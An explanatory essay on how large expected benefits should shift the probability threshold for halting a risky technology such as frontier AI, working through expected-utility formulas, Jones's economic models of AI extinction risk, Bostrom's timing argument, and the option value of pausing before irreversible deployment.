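# How large expected benefits should shift the threshold for halting a risky technology

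## What a halting threshold is and how benefits enter it

A halting threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a government, company or other decision-maker should refuse, pause or withdraw a technology. Refusing a technology keeps it out of use from the start, as when a drug regulator turns down an application. Pausing it stops development or use for a time. Withdrawing it takes away something people may already rely on.

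Regulators have long set such limits as numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect examples from older industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Recent proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) are far looser. In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered the US government several options, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable systems and a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month. Existential risk here means the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly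 its extinction. The group calls this limit "enormously high" compared with the aviation rule. It based the number on how much safety the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, and did not calculate the value of AI's benefits.

Benefits matter to the threshold because stopping or delaying a technology gives up some or all of its upside, which is the gain over the status quo if it succeeds. The gain given up is the foregone benefit. The opposing concern is ruin, a loss after which no further gains are possible, such as extinction, death or bankruptcy. Irreversibility is broader than ruin and covers any choice or harm that nobody can undo later, or only with great difficulty. Halting can therefore be irreversible too. For example, demolishing a power station is hard to reverse but doesn't cause ruin.

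### Stopping a good technology, continuing a bad one

Someone deciding whether to halt a technology without knowing how it will turn out may stop a good one or continue a bad one. A stricter threshold prevents more disasters but also blocks more technologies that would have done no harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which means accepting more mistaken halts to prevent more catastrophes.

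Plain descriptions of the two errors are safer than their usual names, which can have opposite meanings in different fields. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner use "false positive" for needless regulation. Research on drug approval uses the term in the opposite sense. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) call the approval of a bad drug a Type I error, the statistician's term for a false positive.

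People disagree about which error is more common. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases qualified: the US swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count supports this less than it seems to, because some of the unsettled cases may prove to be false alarms, and because it weights every case equally, however large the foregone benefit. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, takes the opposite view and cites a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He found that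 a 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed the arrival of new medicines without measurably improving safety.

A bad outcome also does not prove that the decision was bad. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports an argument by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting that a drug's withdrawal does not necessarily mean the regulator was wrong to approve it, if the approval process could not have detected the harm. Someone who rightly accepts a long series of 1 percent risks should expect about one in a hundred to end badly, though a ruinous outcome would also end the series.

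### The basic rule

Setting a threshold requires weighing the two errors against each other, and the standard tool for this is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly someone prefers it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice under the theory.

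Now give a technology two possible outcomes. Either it succeeds and brings a gain B, or it causes a catastrophe and brings a loss L. Both count from the status quo, which is where halting leaves things and which therefore scores zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − p)B − pL. That is greater than zero when pL is less than (1 − p)B, and rearranging gives the condition that p must be less than

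p* = B/(B + L).

This p* is the halting threshold. B must be an average over all non-catastrophic outcomes, including disappointing ones. The table shows how p* changes.

| Gain B | Loss L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 99 | about 9% |
| 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

With the loss fixed at 99, a larger gain justifies more risk. At the threshold, the odds of catastrophe against success are B to L, so doubling the gain doubles the odds worth accepting. While the gain is small compared with the loss, the threshold probability rises almost in proportion to it. Once the gain exceeds the loss, further increases raise the threshold less and less, and no finite gain brings it to 100 percent.

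The last two rows multiply the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 1 percent. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes only the unit of measurement, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a change of unit never alters which act ranks highest. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, and enormous stakes on both sides are no argument for going ahead or for stopping.

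In practice, gain and loss can easily grow together. The status quo often includes some chance of reaching the same gain later by a safer route. Ruin would destroy that chance too, so a larger gain also means a larger loss. The probability of catastrophe, p, may also rise with the gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the world where it raises living standards most. In that world, the threshold p* and the probability p both rise, so the case for going ahead may be no better.

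### When everything is at stake

Sometimes the catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the status quo, V0. If the technology succeeds, the value of the world is V1. The gain is then V1 − V0 and the loss is V0. They add up to V1, so the threshold is (V1 − V0)/V1, or 1 − V0/V1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the rule in this form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people alive today have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises expected lifespan if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, making V1 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

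The 97 percent figure is the point at which the expected number of years stops rising, assuming that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first and that the only alternative is never to launch. Reading it as an acceptable risk would be a mistake. Bostrom also takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice, and the loss from extinction would then be far greater than 40 years per person.

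### The same rule in medicine and regulation

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this algebra into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, for cases where a doctor must decide on treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the result that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10 percent. The formula looks different from p* because it uses the probability that acting will help, while p is the probability that acting will do damage. At the doctor's threshold, the probability that the patient is healthy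 is B/(B + H), which is p* with H in place of L.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how clinicians may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. This pattern fits the threshold model, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say that calculated thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on, and that this has limited the model's use. They offer two repairs, which also apply to technology. The first is to let people weigh harms and benefits differently. Someone who gives losses double weight would replace L with 2L, and with B = 100 and L = 99 the threshold would drop from about 50 to about 34 percent. The second is to avoid counting the same risk twice. A forecast of a technology's benefits that already includes a deduction for possible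 disaster cannot serve as B, because the formula would deduct the disaster again.

Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that only a few have tried to compare costs and benefits systematically. Shipping is the main exception. Its regulators adopted aviation's ratio of social benefit to deaths, using company revenues as the measure of benefit. This method would work poorly for a technology whose main benefits, such as scientific discoveries, never appear as revenue. Experts convened by AIGI in 2025 likewise said that AI's benefits should be considered alongside its risks but remain hard to estimate.

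Koessler and colleagues read British safety guidance as counting benefits when a regulator sets the limit on risk, but not when the regulator applies it. This would explain why the guidance seems to exclude benefits altogether once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Their reading seems right, because a limit would do little to constrain a company that could reopen it whenever it had an attractive product.

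### Utility, time and hazard

B and L are amounts of utility, which money measures poorly. Most goods have diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further unit is worth less to a person than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, so buying it is sensible for a rich man but foolish for a pauper. Diminishing marginal utility can have a large effect on a halting threshold. Suppose that every doubling of income adds one unit of utility, and that the loss is 99 as before. A gain of 10 then requires incomes to rise about a thousandfold, and raises the threshold only to 9 percent.

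The threshold also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a decider marks down benefits and harms for each year they lie in the future. At 3 percent a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 41 percent of the same benefit today. Discounting usually lowers the threshold when the benefit is a long future, because most of that future is far off while the catastrophe would come soon. In Bostrom's example, with a constant yearly chance of death of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it, a 3 percent discount rate cuts the threshold from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

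A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows how to turn a hazard into a probability. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over twelve months, and the chance of disaster during that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the danger in later months matters only if disaster has not already struck. The rule for p* concerns the total risk of a decision, so a limit stated per month or per hour needs converting before it can be compared with p*. Three AI companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42 percent. An aircraft flying continuously for a month at the aviation limit would run a risk of less than one in a million.

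The background hazard is the risk people face while the technology is not deployed. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If the technology would prevent some of those deaths, the foregone benefit of halting it includes the lives it would have saved.

### Where the rule can fail

The simple rule can go wrong in at least four ways, even for someone who accepts expected utility theory. (Not everyone does: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion and unbounded value among the main challenges to it.)

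- Gains may saturate. If utility has a ceiling, B stops growing however rich the technology makes people, which is why the risk that Jones finds worth taking falls from about 1 in 3 to 4 percent under a more sharply curved measure of utility.
- Waiting may bring information. The rule compares going ahead now with never going ahead, and so leaves out the option value of delay, the worth of keeping the choice open until more is known.
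- Losses may have extreme tails. A single number for L is hard to defend when the average loss depends mostly on rare outcomes that nobody has observed.
- The decider may not bear the loss. A company that collects much of B while strangers bear most of L will arrive at a higher threshold than those strangers would choose.

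## How much risk a large benefit justifies in a single decision

To use the rule for p*, we have to decide how much being richer matters compared with staying alive. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones bases this on two quantities that economists have tried to measure: how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, and how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death. He uses them in two models of an AI that would speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. Society chooses how long to run the AI in the first model, and decides once whether to deploy it in the second.

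### Consumption and survival on one scale

Both models measure welfare with constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility, a family of curves that economists use widely. If c is a person's consumption in a year, the utility of that year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ = 1, the case known as log utility. Gamma (γ) is the curvature, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3. The family gets its name because a person with this kind of utility will stake the same share of their consumption on a given gamble whether they are rich or poor.

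The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, compared with being dead, which counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the other term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. Economists call this bounded utility. Log utility is unbounded, although it rises slowly.

Jones calculates ū from the value of a year of life. He uses a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. This multiple, v(c), equals u(c) divided by c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, v is 6 and γ is 2, then ū must be 7. An average American therefore already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, and future growth, however fast, can add at most 1.

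The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. A person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death values their life at $10 million by this measure. Applying the figure to a gamble with everyone's life is a large extrapolation.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler model, while the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant extinction hazard h. The growth and the hazard both stop when society switches the AI off. Jones also treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, so the discount rate makes no difference.

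Running the AI for a little longer raises consumption at the rate g. It also brings a chance, at the rate h, of losing lives worth v(c) times consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as h × v(c) is less than g, so the best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/h.

People value a year of life more as they get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. An AI worth running today may therefore not be worth the risk later, even if the danger hasn't increased.

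Suppose growth is 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year. Society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, up from six at the start. With log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 1 in 3. With γ = 2, consumption needs to rise only 57 percent, so the AI runs for four and a half years at a total risk of 4 percent.

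If the hazard is 2 percent, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 times consumption, so the AI should never run, whatever the curvature of utility. With log utility, doubling the hazard changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none, and Jones describes both hazards as "completely made up". The result is also sensitive to the figure for consumption. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses $56,000 per person, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. At a hazard of 2 percent, log utility would then favour running the AI for about five years, at a total risk of 10 percent.

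Faster growth justifies a higher hazard when deciding whether to start. The highest hazard at which the AI is worth switching on is g/6, which is 1.7 percent a year for 10 percent growth and 5 percent a year for 30 percent growth. But when utility has a ceiling, faster growth does not always justify more total risk. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, the total risk worth accepting rises from 4.4 percent at 10 percent growth to 5.3 percent at 20 percent growth, then falls to 3.9 percent at 50 percent growth. This is because faster growth brings people close to the ceiling sooner, after which they gain little from running the AI longer.

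The acceptable risk depends on a person's income. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year, and someone with twice the average only 0.8 percent. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports Jones's view that poor countries may tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more than the average person.

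### Whether to deploy it at all

Jones's other model is closer to the halting decision in the previous section. Society either deploys the AI for good or never does. If it deploys, there is a single, immediate chance p that everyone dies. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on. If U is the total discounted welfare of everyone alive now and in the future, the halting threshold is

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

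which is the rule 1 − V0/V1 with welfare totals in place of V0 and V1.

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. He discounts the future by another 1 percent a year after allowing for births, so welfare counts for 2 percent less with each year of delay. With γ = 2, if everyone had the maximum utility of 7 forever, total welfare would be 7/0.02, or 350. People start 1 unit below that maximum. Growth shrinks the gap by 2 percent a year and discounting shrinks its weight by another 2 percent, so the total shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25. Welfare without AI is therefore 350 − 25, or 325.

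With 10 percent growth, the shortfall is 1/0.12, or 8.3, and welfare is 341.7, so the threshold is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The table gives Jones's thresholds for other cases, including a "singularity" in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
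| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when γ = 2. It removes the whole shortfall of 25 and brings welfare to 350, so the threshold is 25/350, or 7.1 percent. Jones's formula gives the same number as 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is the share of maximum utility that people do not have yet, and the 1/2 accounts for ordinary growth, which would deliver half of that gain anyway once later years are discounted.

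With log utility (γ = 1), or anything less curved, infinite consumption has infinite value, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for it. Jones finds this "unappealing" and prefers γ above 1. His reaction is weak evidence about how people value consumption, but his choice has better support elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1 and treats 1.5 as realistic. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a threshold of about 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

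A calibrated model, one whose constants match observed figures, can show which assumptions drive the answer. Here, moving from almost-log utility to γ = 2 lowers the threshold from 35 to 4.9 percent, while moving from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. The formula for p* doesn't include p, the actual risk that AI kills everyone, so p has to be estimated from other evidence. According to SIEPR, Jones says his results are neither predictions nor policy recommendations.

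### Is there really a ceiling?

The low thresholds for γ = 2 and 3 depend on the assumption that the ceiling is fixed. In an extension of *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden reports an objection to this assumption from the economist Philip Trammell. New medicines, foods and devices may let a very rich person today live better than anyone could have a thousand years ago, even with unlimited wealth. If so, the ceiling rises as people invent things, and a technology that speeds up invention would raise it faster.

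A small rise in the ceiling raises the threshold a lot. If AI lifted the ceiling from 7 to 8 and brought 10 percent growth, the threshold for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to about 17 percent. Data on how people trade ordinary goods can't settle how good life could become with goods that don't exist yet, which is a serious weakness in any argument that the gains from AI must saturate.

The 4.9 percent threshold may also be too high. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated most of the economy's "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. This delays the large gains, while the dangers may come sooner because a bad actor needs to damage only one link. If the jump from 2 to 10 percent growth came 20 years after the extinction risk, the threshold for γ = 2 would fall to about 2.3 percent.

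### Why longer lives justify more risk

Halving the death rate has a much larger effect than any amount of consumption. In Jones's example, AI lowers the yearly chance of death from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Future welfare now loses only 1.5 percent of its weight per year, so the maximum total rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or 466.7. Welfare with AI falls 8.7 short of that maximum because consumption is limited, which leaves 458. The threshold is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

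Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the threshold would still be about 26 percent. Faster growth can only improve years that people already have, and those years are already worth 6 out of a possible 7. A longer life adds whole new years, each worth almost 7. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. The same effect explains Bostrom's 97 percent figure.

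The 29 percent threshold also assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. That is pessimistic about ordinary medicine. If medical progress would halve the death rate in 50 years anyway, the threshold would drop to about 20 percent.

### Caring more about the future

In Jones's model, a lower discount rate makes society more cautious only if AI does not lengthen lives. In that case, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. The threshold would approach zero if the future lost almost no weight with time. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI would only get them there sooner, while extinction would deprive them of everything.

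If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent. Future welfare loses 0.55 percent of its weight a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future counts for about 11 times as much if AI succeeds. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He checks this with a simpler case that has a fixed number of births and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the threshold is 50 percent.

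Both results take an impersonal view in which twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tests how much this matters by letting a singularity raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The accepted risk is 52 percent if welfare is proportional to population, and 8 percent if each extra person adds less welfare than the last. (A logarithmic version gives 36 percent, but that figure depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because the version sets the current population to 1, whose logarithm is zero.) Someone who rejects the idea that more people make the world better should not rely on the 91 percent figure.

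### Death, extinction and the status quo

When death is assigned zero utility, the results depend on how far above zero the utility of life today is. Growiec and Prettner use the same family of utility curves and assign zero utility both to death and to life at bare subsistence. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their threshold is 45 percent for log utility, 0.28 percent for γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent for γ = 2. (Their text misprints the 0.28 as 0.0028 percent.) They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk of extinction.

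These tiny thresholds come mostly from the assumed level of consumption today. They require people to consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would be right if subsistence cost about a dollar a year. Utility is then so close to its upper limit that growth can add almost nothing. With γ = 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 times yearly consumption, whereas Jones uses a value of 6 times. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the threshold would be about 0.5 percent. Jones's calibration is more believable because it at least matches what people pay for safety.

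Another objection is that Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) explains that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. He accepts that many people would see extinction as worse, and that this could lower the thresholds. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to see it as worse: people can have children to make up for individual deaths, but not for extinction. If extinction counts as twice as bad as Jones assumes, the threshold for γ = 2 falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent with fast growth alone, and from 29 to 17 percent with longer lives as well. Even then the loss is finite, whereas in the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes it can have no upper limit.

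Jones also assumes that humanity faces no risk of extinction if it never deploys AI. Houlden points out that a constant background hazard of extinction works like extra discounting, because a future that may not happen counts for less. A hazard of 1 percent a year that AI leaves unchanged raises the threshold for γ = 2 and fast growth only slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. But if AI would remove the hazard, even one of 0.1 percent a year, from engineered pandemics or nuclear war for example, would nearly double the threshold, to 9.6 percent. The case for a risky technology is therefore much stronger if it protects people from other disasters, and weaker if it adds to them.

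### Paying to reduce the risk

All of these thresholds are based on a fixed risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes instead that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to measures and behaviour that limited a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones argues only that societies will give up a lot to avoid deaths, not that this was the right amount.

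In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. The life a person has left after those ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.6 of a year's consumption to each person. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive now. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

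Since nobody knows the true risk or how well the spending would work, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. In another third it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. In the main example, a risk of 0.1 percent would justify no spending.

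The simulations provide good reason to spend much more on safety if the spending would reduce risk. They don't show whether it would, because Jones assumes its effectiveness, drawing it uniformly from a range between useless and almost perfect.

If AI makes the rest of a person's life worth $15 million instead of $10 million, the best amount to spend on safety rises from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP, because people have more to lose. So a large benefit can justify accepting more risk when there is no safer option, or paying more for a safer option when there is one.

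### Pausing to make AI safer

Delay is another way to give up some benefit for safety, and Houlden adds it to Jones's simpler model. He first assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year while the AI is off. With almost-log utility, 10 percent annual growth from AI and a hazard of 1 percent a year, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The total risk falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent because stopping the AI no longer means giving up all growth.

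Houlden then supposes that a six-month pause before deployment would lower the AI's yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. With 30 percent growth from AI, he finds that the pause can raise welfare by as much as 3.27 percent or lower it by about 0.4 percent, depending on the curvature of utility and the discount rate.

He also looks for the best length of pause when each year of waiting lowers the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. In his original table, pausing was worthwhile only when utility was weakly curved or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made the code settle on the best choice among similar ones and miss better choices further away. With the error corrected, pausing comes out as worthwhile in cases where the table had shown no pause.

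With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate, 30 percent growth from AI, and a hazard that starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting ten years gives nearly 1 percent more welfare than starting immediately. Waiting is better because people already near the ceiling on utility lose little by delaying extra consumption, while the yearly hazard falls by almost two-thirds.

Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people use the time for safety research. His model also assumes that everyone knows from the start how dangerous the AI is and how quickly the danger will fall. In practice, people might use a pause to find out whether the AI is dangerous.

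## The value of waiting when deployment cannot be undone

If a pause can reveal how dangerous a technology is, a positive expected value is not enough to justify deploying it now. Deploying it gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance is most valuable when nobody can reverse the deployment.

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wilderness when its value was uncertain and development would destroy it permanently. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise Henry's result as saying that someone who expects more information before a later choice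 should take a less irreversible position today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, not about risk. Rauchs and Willinger also found that people's choices in an experiment fitted the effect well, though this doesn't show that people should choose that way.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of two periods, and if it isn't, it loses 25 in each. People can't withdraw it once they deploy it. If they wait one period, they forgo that period's results but learn for certain whether the technology is safe.

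Deploying now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 per period, or 6 over the two periods. Waiting yields nothing in the first period. In the second, people deploy only if the technology is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore better, even though deploying now would be better than never deploying.

The option value of delay in this example is 5, because the information gained by waiting raises the expected gain in the second period from 3 to 8. But waiting gives up an expected gain of 3 in the first period, so its net advantage is 2.

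Uncertainty alone would not justify waiting. If people could withdraw the technology after one period, deploying now would be worth 3 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 11 in total.

If p is the probability of harm, G the gain per period and L the loss per period, waiting gives up an expected gain of (1 − p)G and avoids an expected loss of 2pL. Deploying now is better only if p is below G/(G + 2L). The loss counts twice because an irreversible mistake lasts for both periods, while waiting gives up only one period of gain. The table compares this threshold with the simple one, G/(G + L), which leaves out the chance to learn.

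| Gain per period | Loss per period | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Simple threshold | Threshold with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 6 | 8 | 29% | 17% |
| 20 | 25 | 22 | 16 | 44% | 29% |
| 20 | 50 | 12 | 16 | 29% | 17% |

Doubling the gain makes the technology worth deploying at once, but if the loss doubles too, waiting is better again. So a larger upside still raises the threshold for halting when people can learn by waiting, but the threshold starts lower than it would if they could not.

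The threshold falls further if the technology will last longer. Over ten periods, a mistake brings ten periods of loss, while a one-period pause still gives up one period of gain. With the original gain of 10 and loss of 25, the threshold for deploying without a pause drops from 17 to about 4 percent. This strongly favors a short pause before a very long commitment, provided that the pause is long enough to find out whether deployment would be a mistake.

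That condition often fails. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. In the original example, suppose waiting reveals the truth only with probability r and otherwise leaves everyone as uncertain as before. Waiting is then worth 3 + 5r, which is more than 6 only if r is above 60 percent. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it and how likely they are to learn it in time.

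### How far benefits should exceed costs

Investors face a similar problem when they can't recover the cost of a project. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* lists the three conditions that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave in 1994 for waiting to have value: the investment is at least partly irreversible, its rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some freedom over when to act. Such an opportunity is called a "real option" because it resembles a financial option, the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price.

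McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much waiting can matter. One of their examples is a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands. A government could build it in any later year, but could never restore the ecology afterwards. McDonald and Siegel conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost value of the park, by a definite margin.

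In their model the benefits V rise and fall at random, and the investor can pay a fixed cost F at any time to receive them. The investor should wait until V/F reaches β/(β − 1), where β is the larger solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + aβ = r.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in benefits, a is their expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. If σ is about 14 percent, a is zero and r is 2 percent, then β is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this margin.

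| Assumption changed | Benefits needed before investing |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times the cost |
| Benefits grow by 1% a year on average | 3.4 times |
| Benefits shrink by 5% a year on average | 1.2 times |
| 4% chance each year that the opportunity vanishes | 1.5 times |

A large benefit today is a reason to invest, since it brings V closer to the required multiple of the cost, but expected growth in the benefit is a reason to wait, since the investor keeps that growth while waiting. If delay would cause the benefit to shrink or disappear, the investor should demand a smaller margin. This distinction applies to other technologies, but the "twice the cost" figure does not, because at worst this investor loses most of the money spent on the project, whereas a dangerous technology may cause far more damage than it cost to build.

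### When faster growth should slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) extends the argument to a technology whose growth also makes it more dangerous. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which it does damage every year in any sector still using it. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming.

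A sector should adopt the new technology if

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)].

QO and QN are the qualities of the old and new technologies, gO and gN are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The comparative advantage α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage per unit of quality. The left side is the extra output from adopting the technology now.

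The right side is the expected loss. μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly hazard of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the yearly hazard of being trapped in a disaster. The square brackets contain the loss if that happens, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage from the new one, net of what it still produces.

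For example, let the old technology have quality 1 and the new one 1.5. Comparative advantage is 1, damage is 2, the combined hazard is 0.01 a year, the discount rate is 8 percent and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The gain from adopting is then 0.5. If the new technology grows by 3 percent a year, the expected loss is

0.01 × (1/0.06 + 1.5/0.05) = 0.467,

so the sector should adopt it. If it grows by 5 percent, the last term becomes 1.5/0.03, the expected loss rises to 0.667, and the sector should wait. The switch from adopting to waiting comes at 3.5 percent growth. Equivalently, the highest hazard worth accepting falls from about 1.07 percent a year at 3 percent growth to 0.75 percent at 5 percent.

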